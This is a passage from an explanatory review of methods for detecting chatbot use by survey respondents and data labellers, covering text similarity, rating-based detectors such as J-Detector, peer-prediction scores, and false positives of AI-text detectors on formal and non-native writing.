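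We would expect this increase if some participants had begun pasting in chatbot answers, but 25 of those 40 answers came from one Mechanical Turk survey about cybercrime, and none came from the Prolific survey. The earlier and later surveys also covered different subjects. At a threshold of 0.7, the order reversed, with 11.0% of the 2021 answers and 9.7% of the later ones above it. Moderate similarity to a chatbot's answer is therefore common in honest work, and only near-copies are useful evidence that a participant used a chatbot.

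In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero compared human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT with answers they generated with language models. The model answers were more alike and more positive, especially about social groups. The human answers used more concrete and emotional language, according to Zulkey. Using older studies guarantees that people wrote the human answers, but real participants might prompt a chatbot differently than the researchers did or edit what it writes.

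In Xu and Malkin's study of participants' submissions, suspected model answers had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.125, against 0.099 for the rest, in addition to the gap in embedding similarity described earlier. But the suspected answers were also longer, with a median of 31 words instead of 12, so length may account for some of both gaps. The size of the gap also depends on the measure. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, the flagged summaries were far more alike than the rest on the main homogeneity measure, but the two groups' BERTScores were much closer, at 91.4 and 87.4.

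Comparing answers with one another can raise suspicions about some that a text detector would pass. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2025) reports on 49 answers with similar openings, order and tone, which the researchers noticed while analysing two Prolific surveys from 2025. For example, a participant in South Africa and one in the United States each described a small programming problem, then how ChatGPT helped, then what they had gained. A commercial detector rated 38 of the 49 as 100% AI-generated, four as partly AI-generated and seven as 0%.

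De Souza Santos and colleagues treat all 49 as fabricated, partly because the seven resembled the others so closely. But they had no independent proof, and people asked about using ChatGPT at work would tend to answer in roughly that order anyway. The seven answers might be model text that the detector missed, or honest answers that the researchers wrongly excluded.

### When honest answers match and model answers don't

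People who write their own answers tend to give similar ones when the question is narrow. Xu and Malkin asked participants for the shape of a red ball, and 68.6% of those they did not suspect of using a model described it as "round" or a "circle", while 80.4% of suspected model users said "sphere" or "spherical". Both groups gave highly uniform answers, so uniformity alone would not have separated them. Feedback guidelines can have the same effect. If labellers have to comment on correctness and then clarity, their rationales will tend to follow that order whether a person or a model writes them.

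The contrast was clearer on an open question that asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected model users, 16 chose someone from science, compared with one of the other participants. Alan Turing came up six times and Leonardo da Vinci five. But in Xu and Malkin's informal tests, ChatGPT often suggested da Vinci, Gemini suggested Ada Lovelace and Grok suggested Elon Musk. Three labellers who each used a different chatbot could therefore seem to have independent opinions. Xu and Malkin also point out that comparing submissions with pre-generated model answers works only if the researcher knows roughly how participants prompt their chatbots.

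A developer can allow for similarity that comes from the task only by knowing how similar honest labellers' responses are on that task. Supervised sessions or data from before chatbots could supply this baseline if the guidelines and item types are the same.

### One person's answers taken together

A labeller who asks a chatbot to imitate a particular person might avoid resembling other labellers but still answer too consistently from one question to the next. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie tested this in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026), using three surveys from before 2020. A language model described each real respondent's style, interests and usual answer length, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then filled in the survey as that person.

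The agent's answers varied less in length than people's. In a survey of PhD students, the standard deviation of answer length divided by the mean was 0.33 for the agent and 0.67 for people. The agent's shortest answer was typically six words, and people's was two. In a survey on mental health, the agent filled in 10 open-ended fields, while people filled in two. Its answers also stayed slightly closer to the questions.

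Wang and colleagues turned these four signs into a detector that needs only five known human responses. For each sign, it measures how far a respondent departs from the human median in the direction expected of a model, and it uses the largest departure as the score. Its AUROC averaged 0.75, compared with 0.61 for the best existing text detector in each test. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 27.7% of the agent's submissions, compared with 12.0%, which is an improvement but still misses nearly three quarters of them.

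The text detectors did much better when a model answered each question without imitating anyone. In that setting, mean log-likelihood, averaged over each respondent's answers, had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.93. Predictability may therefore be enough to catch a labeller who pastes in a chatbot's first answer, and comparing answers helps more with one who tries to disguise it.

The behavioural detector also needs several answers from each person. Its AUROC fell to 0.66 when half the open-ended fields were removed. Feedback projects collect plenty of answers per labeller, but their forms suppress some of the signs the detector uses. If every field is compulsory, the number of completed fields is uninformative, and a 10-word minimum rules out the two-word answers that were a sign of human writing in the PhD survey. Variation in length would still be measurable, but a limit of 10 to 50 words reduces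 it for everyone.

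## Can model use be detected when the labeller leaves only a rating?

A preference label of +2 contains no words, so a text detector has nothing to score. The closest equivalent of a perplexity test is to have a language model rate the same responses and check whether its ratings match the labeller's. *Who's Your Judge?* (Li et al.) tested this method on four datasets with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and found that it did no better than guessing. People and models agree on many comparisons because one response is plainly better, so a match is weak evidence that a model produced the label.

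Ratings can still contain other evidence of model use. A labeller's scores for different qualities may move together, for example if correctness and coherence always rise and fall at the same time. Scores may also follow features of the rated responses, such as length, more closely than people's scores usually do. When several people rate the same items, a developer can check whether a labeller ever agrees with the others where a model would have given a different rating.

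### How model judges rate

Language models often use a rating scale differently from people. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded papers that other models had written for a Polish legal exam. It gave every paper a higher score than the human examiners did, and its scores barely differed between strong and weak papers. A developer could look for scores that are unusually high and close together, although a lenient person would produce them too.

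Changes in a labeller's accuracy over a session may also help detect model use. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the repetitive tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work. People's performance changes over a session but the models' did not, so the paper suggests that flat accuracy over many trials may be a sign of automation. A developer could measure accuracy only on items with a known right answer, and preference tasks have few of those.

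Model judges are also biased towards features that have little to do with a response's quality. Studies that Li and colleagues cite found that they favour responses that are longer, more complex, more fluent or more confident in tone. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers that could partly predict a model judge's verdicts from the scoring rubric, without the responses. When the researchers reversed a response or a criterion, the judges often failed to change their verdicts to match. A developer could test for model use by planting a few reversed items among the real ones, but labellers who skim the instructions would fail them too.

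### J-Detector

Li and colleagues built J-Detector, which learns from examples how model judges' ratings differ from people's. For each judgment, it uses the scores given and measurements of the rated responses. Some measurements are simple statistics, such as the number of words, the share of distinct words, a readability index, the depth of the grammatical structure and the frequency of hedges like "may" and "possibly". Others are scores that Qwen3-8B gives the responses for style, wording and format, and for the qualities that the labeller had to rate. Qwen3-8B's scores roughly indicate how another model would have rated the responses, because model judges share some biases. When a judgment compares two responses, the detector also uses the differences between their measurements.

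If a labeller's preferences over 50 comparisons follow length much more closely than other people's do, that is some evidence that the labeller used a model. A single preference for the longer response is not evidence, because that response may be better. J-Detector learns how much weight to give each link between ratings and a feature such as length.

A classifier made of decision trees turns all this into a logit, the logarithm of the odds that a model made the judgment. J-Detector adds up the logits for a group of judgments from one source. A judgment with a 60% probability of coming from a model has a logit of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Four of these add up to 1.62, which corresponds to 84%, and sixteen add up to 6.49, or 99.8%. As with pooled rationales, an honest labeller's habits also add up, so a preference for long responses would be counted sixteen times in sixteen judgments.

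To train and test the detector, they built JD-Bench, which combines human judgments from four existing datasets with judgments that 20 language models made for the same tasks. They report results mainly as F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged groups that really came from a model) with the true positive rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

The table shows results for groups of four judgments. RoBERTa, the conventional text classifier, received only the scores. The ranges for J-Detector cover three kinds of decision-tree classifier.

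| Dataset | What the judge provides | RoBERTa, F1 | J-Detector, F1 | J-Detector, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Five scores for one response | 98.1% | 99.5–99.8% | 1.00 |
| NeurIPS peer reviews | Five scores for one paper | 96.2% | 97.0–98.7% | 1.00 |
| ANTIQUE | Relevance of three passages to a question | 30.0% | 82.6–85.4% | 0.91–0.93 |
| HelpSteer3 | One preference from −3 to +3 | 50.9% | 68.1–74.0% | 0.73–0.77 |

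Five scores per judgment are nearly enough on their own to identify a model. When Li and colleagues used only one of the five NeurIPS scores, F1 fell from 97.2% to 72.3%. A single preference contains hardly any pattern, so measurements of the responses become essential. Giving RoBERTa the responses as well, cut to fit its limit of 512 tokens, didn't help. It didn't help Longformer either, which can read 4,096 tokens, so such classifiers seem to have trouble working out the relevant features themselves.

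The HelpSteer3 result is weaker than it looks. If half the groups come from a model, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 50% and a TPR of 100%, for an F1 of 66.7%. J-Detector, with an AUROC of 0.77, does better than that, but not by much. If its scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, it would catch about 27% of model-made groups at a false positive rate of 5%, and about 10% at a rate of 1%.

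### What makes ratings easier or harder to detect

Detection works much better with more judgments. On HelpSteer3, F1 rose from 63.9% for single preferences to 85.0% for groups of 16. F1 on the same dataset fell from 72.9% to 57.7% when Li and colleagues made the scale coarser by merging the three degrees of preference on each side into one. A developer who stores only which response won therefore loses evidence of model use.

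They summarise these effects in a formula for how detectable a group of judgments is:

detectability = 1 − exp(−β × m × d × log S × Δ²)

Here m is the number of judgments, d is the number of scores in each, and S is the number of levels on the scale. Δ is the total variation distance between human and model ratings, and β is a constant that depends on the dataset and the model. For four HelpSteer2 judgments, m × d × log S is 4 × 5 × ln 5 = 32.2. For sixteen HelpSteer3 preferences, on the seven-level scale that JD-Bench uses, it is 16 × 1 × ln 7 = 31.1. The two groups contain about the same amount of rating data, but the F1 score was above 99% for the HelpSteer2 judgments and 85.0% for the HelpSteer3 preferences. The models' five-part ratings must therefore have differed more from people's than their preferences did. This makes it harder to check preference data, the kind that reward models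 mostly need.

The most serious problem appears when the judgments come from several models. Li and colleagues mixed judgments from two, three, five or ten models in both the training and the test data. On HelpSteer2, F1 fell from 99.8% to 66.9%, about what flagging everything would achieve with balanced classes. J-Detector's near-perfect score seems to have come largely from learning one model's scoring patterns, such as the scores it usually gives for complexity or verbosity, rather than a general difference between models and people. The drop was small on the NeurIPS reviews, so models may share more scoring patterns when they review papers.

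The detector tells us only a limited amount about model bias. Li and colleagues ranked the features that influenced it most. The complexity score ranked highest on HelpSteer2, and the reviewer's stated confidence ranked highest on the NeurIPS reviews. They take these results as signs that model judges favour complex responses and are overconfident. But the ranking only shows which features best separated human from model ratings in these datasets. A model that used the confidence scale differently from reviewers, without being overconfident, would produce the same result.

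*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes J-Detector as a tool for auditing evaluation pipelines. This use makes sense if the auditor knows which model might have done the judging and can collect examples from it. But labellers choose their own chatbots and write their own prompts, so a feedback dataset is closer to the mixed case.

Newer chatbots are probably harder to detect as well. In JD-Bench, larger models were harder to detect than smaller ones from the same family, and models built for reasoning or judging were harder to detect than standard ones. Models with higher scores on LMArena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes, were also harder to detect, so models whose answers people prefer seem to judge more like people too. The newest models in the benchmark, such as GPT-5-mini, date from 2025.

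When labellers leave some text, ratings can add to the evidence it provides. With only 60 training examples from the NeurIPS reviews, a text classifier scored 67.2%, J-Detector 64.4% and the two together 74.6%. When 15% of the reviews had no text, the scores were 90.5%, 86.2% and 99.3% respectively. A developer whose labellers write very short rationales is in a similar position and could also combine text and ratings.

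### Agreement that a model can't explain

J-Detector has to learn from examples of model judgments. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang and colleagues propose a score that needs no such training, called conditioned correlated agreement. It comes from research on peer prediction, which scores people's answers by how well they predict other people's when nobody knows the right ones. (Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to the answers of language models instead of labellers.)

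Two people who study the same comparison will sometimes agree with each other and disagree with a chatbot. Labellers who copied the chatbot can't do this, because they know nothing about the comparison beyond its answer. The score measures this extra agreement in four steps:

1. The developer has a language model answer the same questions, and sorts the questions by its answer.
2. Within each of these sets, the developer calculates how often a labeller agrees with a randomly chosen peer on the same question.
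3. From this, the developer subtracts how often the labeller's answer to one question matches the peer's answer to a different question in the same set. This is the agreement to expect by chance.
4. The labeller's score is the average over the sets, weighted by how common each of the model's answers is.

Suppose that, on the questions where the developer's model answered A, two honest labellers both choose A 50% of the time, both choose B 30% of the time, and differ on the other 20%, with each choosing A on half of those. Their agreement is 0.80. Each chooses A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, so their chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and the score is 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28. A labeller who copies the model always chooses A on these questions. The copier agrees with an honest peer 60% of the time, but would also match the peer's answers to other questions in this set 60% of the time,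 so the score is 0.60 − 0.60 = 0.

The sorting in step 1 makes the copier detectable. Suppose the model answers A on half of the questions and B on the other half, and the distribution of honest labellers' answers on the B questions mirrors the distribution on the A questions. The table compares the scores with and without sorting.

| Pair of labellers | Agreement | Score without sorting | Score with sorting |
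|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest labellers | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| One honest labeller and one copier | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Two copiers | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

Without sorting, two people who copied the same chatbot would look like the best labellers in the project.

On a scale with more than two options, the method counts two answers as agreeing, even if they differ, when they occur together on the same question within a set more often than chance would predict. For example, "A slightly better" and "A clearly better" might count as agreement. These pairings come from the labellers' own answers, so a large number of copiers could distort them.

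The copier's score was exactly 0 in the example because its chatbot always gave the same answer as the developer's. Real chatbots' answers vary, especially on close calls. Suppose a fifth of the A questions are close calls, on which the copier's chatbot answers B half the time and honest labellers answer B 80% of the time. On the rest, the chatbot always answers A and honest labellers answer B 30% of the time. The copier now agrees with an honest peer on 66% of the questions, compared with 58% expected by chance, so its score is 0.08. The copier gets some credit because the variation in its chatbot's answers carries information about the question that the developer's single run did not capture.

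### Tests with simulated copiers

Real datasets don't record which labellers cheated, so Zhang and colleagues simulated the cheating. One of their datasets has 10,461 preference questions, each with answers from two ordinary labellers and two experts. They replaced up to 20% of the labellers with copiers, who gave a language model's answer to every question. They replaced up to another 20% with simulated labellers who answered at random, and up to 20% more with ones who almost always gave the most common answer. Then they measured how well each method ranked the honest labellers above the rest.

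With GPT-4 as the copied model, the conditioned score had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for four simpler or older methods. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, the conditioned score's AUROC was 0.77 or lower, while the other methods' were 0.45 or lower, which means they ranked a cheater and an honest labeller in the wrong order more often than not.

One of the older methods, Dawid and Skene (1979), estimates how often each labeller gives each wrong answer. It starts with a guess at the right answers, uses it to estimate each labeller's reliability, uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats until the results settle. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) points out that methods of this family assume labellers make mistakes independently, but language models with similar training data do not. Several labellers who copy the same chatbot can look as if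 they reached the same answers independently.

The advantage of the conditioned score depended heavily on the copied model. The table shows the average AUROC on the preference data.

| Model that the copiers used | Plain agreement with peers | Dawid–Skene | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
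| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

For the four weaker models, the 1979 method was at least as good. Their preferences probably differed so much from people's that anyone who copied them stood out as a poor labeller. GPT-4's labels had more in common with an expert's than two experts' labels had with each other. This was no longer true once Zhang and colleagues conditioned on a second run of GPT-4. Today's chatbots are much stronger than GPT-4, so the first row of the table is the best guide to what a developer would face now.

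The conditioned score outperformed the other methods more consistently when people labelled social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic. Across three kinds of label and five models whose labels were copied, its average AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.94, and it was always the best method or within 0.02 of the best.

The 0.85 should be read with care because it covers all the simulated cheaters, and on average only about a third of them copied a model. The rest answered at random or gave the most common answer. Random answers are easy to recognise because they don't agree with anyone else's. The simulated copiers also used a model for every question, whereas the chat histories described earlier suggest that most labellers who use chatbots do so only occasionally. A labeller who copied a tenth of the answers would score only about a tenth lower than an honest one.

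Zhang and colleagues prove that honest work earns the highest score, to within a small error, if two conditions hold. A copier's answer must add almost no information about the right answer once the developer knows its own model's answer, and two copiers' answers must have almost nothing in common beyond what that model's answer accounts for. When the researchers checked these conditions with real model outputs, both failed. Even two runs of the same model had something in common that a third run didn't account for.

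A weaker condition is enough to deter labellers who answer some questions honestly and copy or guess on the rest. Two honest labellers must share more information, after conditioning, than a copier shares with an honest labeller or another copier. This generally held when the developer and the copiers used the same model. The exception was GPT-4 on the preference data, where shared information was 0.256 between two copiers and 0.225 between two honest labellers. The method probably still worked there because copiers made up at most a fifth of the crowd, so it mostly compared them with honest labellers.

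Neither the weaker condition nor the simulations cover a labeller who forms an opinion, looks at a chatbot's answer and then combines the two. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which two labellers who do this score higher than two honest ones. The experts in *The LLM Effect* behaved somewhat like this, drifting towards a model's suggestions without trying to cheat.

The developer also has to guess which chatbot the copiers used. When the developer's model differed from the copiers' model, much of the copiers' agreement with other people remained. The proposed remedy is to calculate the score for each plausible model and keep the lowest, since an honest labeller should score well against all of them. This gave the most robust results in simulations where the copiers picked one of two models and the developer knew both. Zhang and colleagues argue that a wide variety of chatbots would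 be less of a problem, because copiers who had little in common would be outliers. That was true of weak models that disagreed with everyone, but the argument would fail for strong models that all agree with people.

The method at least takes little compute to try. In most of the tests, running the developer's model on half the questions was enough to beat the same score without sorting, and sometimes a fifth sufficed. It needs several labellers per question, and each labeller must answer enough questions for the averages to be stable. In the preference dataset, labellers answered about 180 each.

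### Honest labellers who agree with models

Both J-Detector and the conditioned score depend on people judging differently from models, and on some tasks they no longer do. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 political science papers. They labelled 100 texts for each task themselves, working separately, and had 13 language models label the same texts from the same instructions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

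α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. On the seven tasks where the three researchers agreed most, their alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha of 0.47 to 0.64 with the researchers. On the other seven tasks, the researchers' alpha was 0.28, and the same models had an alpha of 0.29 to 0.44 with them.

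The texts that were hard for people were also hard for the models. On the tasks with higher agreement, the models matched a researcher about 89% of the time when the other two researchers agreed, and about 66% when they didn't. A developer therefore can't expect to detect model use from errors on easy items or confidence on hard ones.

Nakamura and colleagues also paid 165 crowd workers to label some of the texts, with copying and pasting disabled. The crowd workers agreed with the researchers less than the models did. On tasks like these, a crowd worker whose labels are unusually close to careful experts' labels is either very good or using a model, and it's impossible to tell which from the labels alone.

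Preferences between chatbot responses depend more on taste than these questions do, so human and model judgments may differ more. But the pattern also appears outside political science. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), six people sorted web documents by subject, type, educational level and depth of reasoning, and each agreed more with two strong language models than with the other people.

When honest labellers usually agree with a model, their conditioned score is low because their answers vary little once the model's answer is fixed. If two honest labellers both chose A on 92% of the questions that the developer's model answered A, both chose B on 4% and differed on 4%, they would agree 96% of the time. That is more than in the earlier example, but chance agreement would rise to 88.7%, so their score would fall from 0.28 to 0.07. This is slightly below the 0.08 of the copier whose chatbot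 gave inconsistent answers on close calls.

Clearer guidelines could have the same effect, because they make human labels more reliable but also easier for a model to reproduce. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the vague instructions for one task, agreement among the three of them rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 to 0.64.

### Could a model pass as one of the labellers?

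A developer can test in advance whether a model would blend in on a particular task. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) calculated Krippendorff's alpha for a group of people, then recalculated it with GPT-4o mini replacing each person in turn, and repeated this on many random resamples of the items. The paper used an equivalence test, which looks for evidence that the difference is smaller than a set margin, because an ordinary significance test can miss a real difference when the sample is small. It based the margin on how much alpha varied between two separate groups of people.

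GPT-4o mini passed the equivalence test on film ratings (p = 0.004) but failed it on judgments of whether politicians' statements were true (p = 0.155). The failure does not establish a difference. On the political statements, alpha was almost identical for people alone (0.098) and with the model (0.100), and the test was very uncertain because the margin was 0.034 with a standard deviation of 0.030.

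Alpha was also insensitive here, because the group had 43 people and replacing one person has less effect in a larger group. Even replacing people with random labels lowered alpha only from 0.098 to 0.090. The distribution of ratings was more informative. GPT-4o mini avoided "true" and "false" and stayed near the middle of the scale, while people used the ends more. J-Detector could use such a pattern, although a cautious person might rate the same way.

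The test also requires the same group of people to label all the items, which is rare in feedback work. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. For each item, it draws three human labels at random, replaces one with the model's, and compares agreement with and without the replacement. A model passes if there is good evidence that it increases disagreement by less than 10%. About 100 items are often enough.

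In tests of 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, 35.3% of the model-dataset combinations passed with a standard prompt, and 47.3% passed with the best of five prompts for each. The results depended mainly on the task, so a developer can't assume that a model that stands out on one kind of item will stand out on another.

In many of the passing cases, the model raised agreement among the people. The test by He and colleagues would reject a model that raised agreement by more than the margin, because it would no longer be equivalent to a person. That rejection is the more useful result for someone looking for contamination, since unusually high agreement with other labellers is a possible sign of a model. However, a developer would also hope to see high agreement from a conscientious labeller.

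## Which human labellers are wrongly flagged?

An honest labeller's prose, as well as their ratings, can resemble a model's. The best-known worry is that people who write in a second language will be wrongly flagged. More recent evidence suggests that this happens to people who write formally and to people who use software to polish their own words.

### Writing in a second language

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by Chinese students and 88 school essays by American eighth-graders. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports that the detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays and 5.1% of the Americans'. It also reports that all seven flagged the same 19.8% of the Chinese students' essays, and that these essays had low perplexity. The worst detector flagged nearly 98%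 of the Chinese students' essays, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025).

The usual explanation is that people with a smaller vocabulary choose more common words, which a language model can predict more easily. When Al Ali and colleagues scored the same essays with a newer model, mean surprisal was lower for the Chinese students (2.50) than for the Americans (2.99). But the two groups also differed in age and task, so language background may not explain the whole gap.

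The pattern reversed in Czech, where essays by learners had a mean surprisal of 3.48, against 3.19 for essays by native schoolchildren. Al Ali and colleagues explain that learners' limited vocabulary lowers surprisal while their mistakes raise it, and that Czech's complex word forms probably lead to more mistakes. None of the three detectors they tried was consistently biased against non-native writers of Czech.

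They also ran a recent commercial detector, Plagramme, on the English essays from 2023. It flagged 23.1% of the Chinese students' essays and none of the Americans'. That rate is well below 61.3% but still far too high for checking labellers. Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with surprisal, so low perplexity doesn't seem to cause the remaining errors.

Text length may matter too. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). This is a vendor's own finding, but it is a bad sign for feedback data, since even the longest justifications in HelpSteer3 stop at 250 words. (For autistic writers, the same paper describes the evidence of wrongful flags as anecdotal.)

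### Formal prose by native writers

Smirnov found that formal writing by native speakers caused more false positives than second-language writing. He fine-tuned ELECTRA, a small pretrained language model, to tell human from AI text, and ran it on 600 formal student essays. It gave the median essay a 99.5% probability of being AI-written. At its default threshold, the detector flagged 70% of the essays and 33.5% of a sample of *New York Times* articles. A public detector, chatgpt-detector-roberta, flagged 56% of the essays at a threshold that should have given a 1% false positive rate.

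The 1% was nominal because the threshold was set using informal human writing. When Smirnov set eight detectors to a 5% false positive rate on informal text, the four strongest flagged between 71% and 98% of the formal essays, and the other four flagged between 2% and 12%. A single detector's results also depend heavily on the threshold. ELECTRA flagged 40% of the essays at a nominal 1% false positive rate, but only 5.5% at a threshold Smirnov chose to catch 90% of AI text from familiar sources.

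In another run at a similar setting, ELECTRA flagged 8.0% of the formal essays, 7.1% of scientific papers, 0.8% of the newspaper articles and 0.5% of Reddit posts. It flagged about 0.1% of non-native essays and transcripts of African-American English. This is nearly the opposite of the 2023 result and suggests that who is at risk of being wrongly flagged depends on the detector and the threshold its owner sets.

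The problem also occurs outside English prose. A similar detector for Chinese flagged 14.5% of Wikipedia text and 1.8% of informal text. One for Python flagged conventional human-written functions about twice as often as unusual ones, which matters for programmers who write demonstrations.

### What a detector inherits

Smirnov argues that fine-tuning mostly amplifies something the pretrained model already contains. Smirnov took a model that had not been trained on any detection task, used it to turn texts into vectors, and subtracted the average vector for human texts from the average for AI texts. The result is a direction that runs from human-like to AI-like. A text's position along this direction is the inherited part of the later detector's score, and whatever fine-tuning adds at right angles to it is the residual.

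On text from generators that the detector had not seen in training, the inherited part alone had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.86, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for the residual and 0.84 for the whole detector. The residual helps with familiar generators but is nearly useless with new ones. A simple classifier that used the untuned model's vectors reached 0.752, compared with 0.831 after full fine-tuning, so about three quarters of the accuracy above chance was available before fine-tuning. However, the inherited part also gives formal writers their high scores.

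Smirnov interprets the inherited direction as typicality, but the evidence for this is mixed. AUROC on unseen generators fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when he compared human and AI texts with equal positions along the direction, but only to 0.83 when he instead matched the texts on perplexity under an outside model. He concludes that outside perplexity is a poor proxy for the typicality the detector measures internally. A sceptic could reply that the direction is closely aligned with the difference between AI and human text, so matching on it would weaken detection whatever the direction represented.

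An experiment with grammar correction is more convincing. Smirnov made minimal corrections to non-native essays, keeping their content and roughly their length. The detector's probability that a model had written them rose by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times the rise for essays by fluent native writers. An essay that started at 0.40 would cross a threshold of 0.50. Editing newspaper articles that were already clean had almost no effect, so editing itself was not the cause. Raising a generator's temperature, which makes its text less typical, lowered the scores.

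### Why normalised scores treat formal writers better

Zero-shot detectors differ greatly in how they rank formal and informal human writing. Smirnov measured this with an AUROC that compares formal human texts with informal ones, so a value above 0.5 means that the detector tends to score the formal texts as more machine-like.

| Score | AUROC, formal above informal |
|---|---|
| LogRank | 0.907 |
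| Share of top-ranked words (GLTR) | 0.870 |
| Mean log-likelihood | 0.675 |
| Binoculars | 0.454 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.328 |

The first three scores measure only predictability. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT also correct for the expected surprisal, which is probably lower in formal prose too. Suppose a formal explanation has a log-perplexity of 2.0 against an expected 1.9, and a chatty one has 3.1 against an expected 3.0. The formal writer looks much more like a machine by perplexity, but the Binoculars ratios are nearly equal, at 1.05 and 1.03. The correction cancels most of the difference, as it did in the capybara example.

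Smirnov also tried to estimate the missing human term of the likelihood ratio more directly, by tuning a copy of GPT-2 on human writing and using it as the comparison. With the best weighting, AUROC for distinguishing AI text from formal essays rose from 0.81 to 0.91.

Fast-DetectGPT's 0.328, though, means that it ranked the informal text as more machine-like in about two thirds of pairs, so a developer who switched to it might shift some of the risk to casual writers. A ranking also doesn't show how often a detector wrongly flags human text. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on about 105,000 documents that non-native writers had sent to an editing service before ChatGPT, many of them academic papers. Binoculars flagged 0.0% of the unedited documents and Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25.2%.

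Log-likelihood and LogRank flagged essentially all of them, but we can't infer much about bias from this. Park and colleagues converted every detector's score to a scale from 0 to 1 and set the threshold at 0.5, which was evidently a bad choice for those two. They also included no AI text, so Binoculars' perfect record could be partly due to a strict threshold.

### Is the problem impossible to fix?

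Smirnov claims that no detector of this kind can both generalise to new models and treat formal writers fairly. To catch 90% of text from unseen generators, ELECTRA had to flag 69% of formal human writing from other corpora.

Part of the argument is a proof. Suppose a detector's decision depends on a single number, such as a text's position along the typicality direction. Then at every threshold

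TPR − FPR ≤ δ

where δ is the total variation distance between that number's distributions for AI text and for formal human text. If δ is 0.3, a detector that catches 90% of AI text must flag at least 60% of formal human text. Moving the threshold or rescaling the scores can't help, because neither changes how much the distributions overlap.

The proof is sound, but it assumes that a detector depends on a single number, and real detectors don't have to. In Smirnov's tests, one direction was enough to reproduce detection on familiar text, but text from new sources required between 3 and 10. The assumption is therefore weakest for text from new sources, which is where he says the problem can't be fixed.

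The remaining evidence comes from experiments in which Smirnov tried six kinds of fix on ELECTRA and two similar models. Erasing the typicality direction preserved detection but raised the false positive rate on formal essays by 10.7 percentage points. Penalising ELECTRA during training for following predictability reduced its AUROC on other models' text from 0.94 to 0.21. Training on labelled formal human writing cut the share of essays flagged from 68% to 42%. A more aggressive version reduced this to 14%, but the detector then flagged 80% of essays by non-native writers.

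He also compared 56 public detectors and found that those that generalised best tended to be the least fair to formal writers, with a correlation of −0.85. His chart of this trade-off leaves out 20 detectors that did badly on both counts. If the correlation leaves them out too, it exaggerates the trade-off, because they don't fit it. No detector did well on both counts by his cut-offs, but one missed by less than 0.005.

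The 69% figure applies to a narrow situation. When the formal writing came from the same domain as the AI text, catching 90% of the AI text meant wrongly flagging 13% of the formal writing. The rate was 22% when the AI text came from recent commercial models. One eight-billion-parameter detector flagged 61% of newspaper articles at its default threshold. Changing only the threshold reduced that to 16%, and the detector still caught 90% of AI text.

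Most of the detectors Smirnov names are small or old, including two that OpenAI released in 2019. He doesn't name Pangram or GPTZero among those he tested, and SPADE, which also models human text, came out six months later. The result is good evidence against using a free classifier on expert prose, but much weaker evidence about detection in general.

### Commercial detectors

Independent tests of the leading commercial detectors have found very few false positives. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés, and had four language models write counterparts. Their headline error rates are too low for every detector because they optimised the thresholds for each genre on the same passages. They also report results at a fixed threshold of 0.5, where Pangram flagged none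 of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on the model. An open RoBERTa detector flagged 95% of the human passages, so AI detectors differ too much for any general verdict on bias.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) covers essays that are closer to expert writing. Applicants to an American master's programme in public policy each submitted at least five essays of 250 to 500 words. Among those who applied before ChatGPT was available, GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%, so the error rate per essay must have been lower still. Isley and colleagues found no sign that international applicants, or people who had taken an English test, were wrongly flagged more often.

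Neither detector produced any false positives in three smaller tests from 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI used 495 passages by established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, in fields from chemistry to theology. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used 200 human texts from the RAID benchmark.

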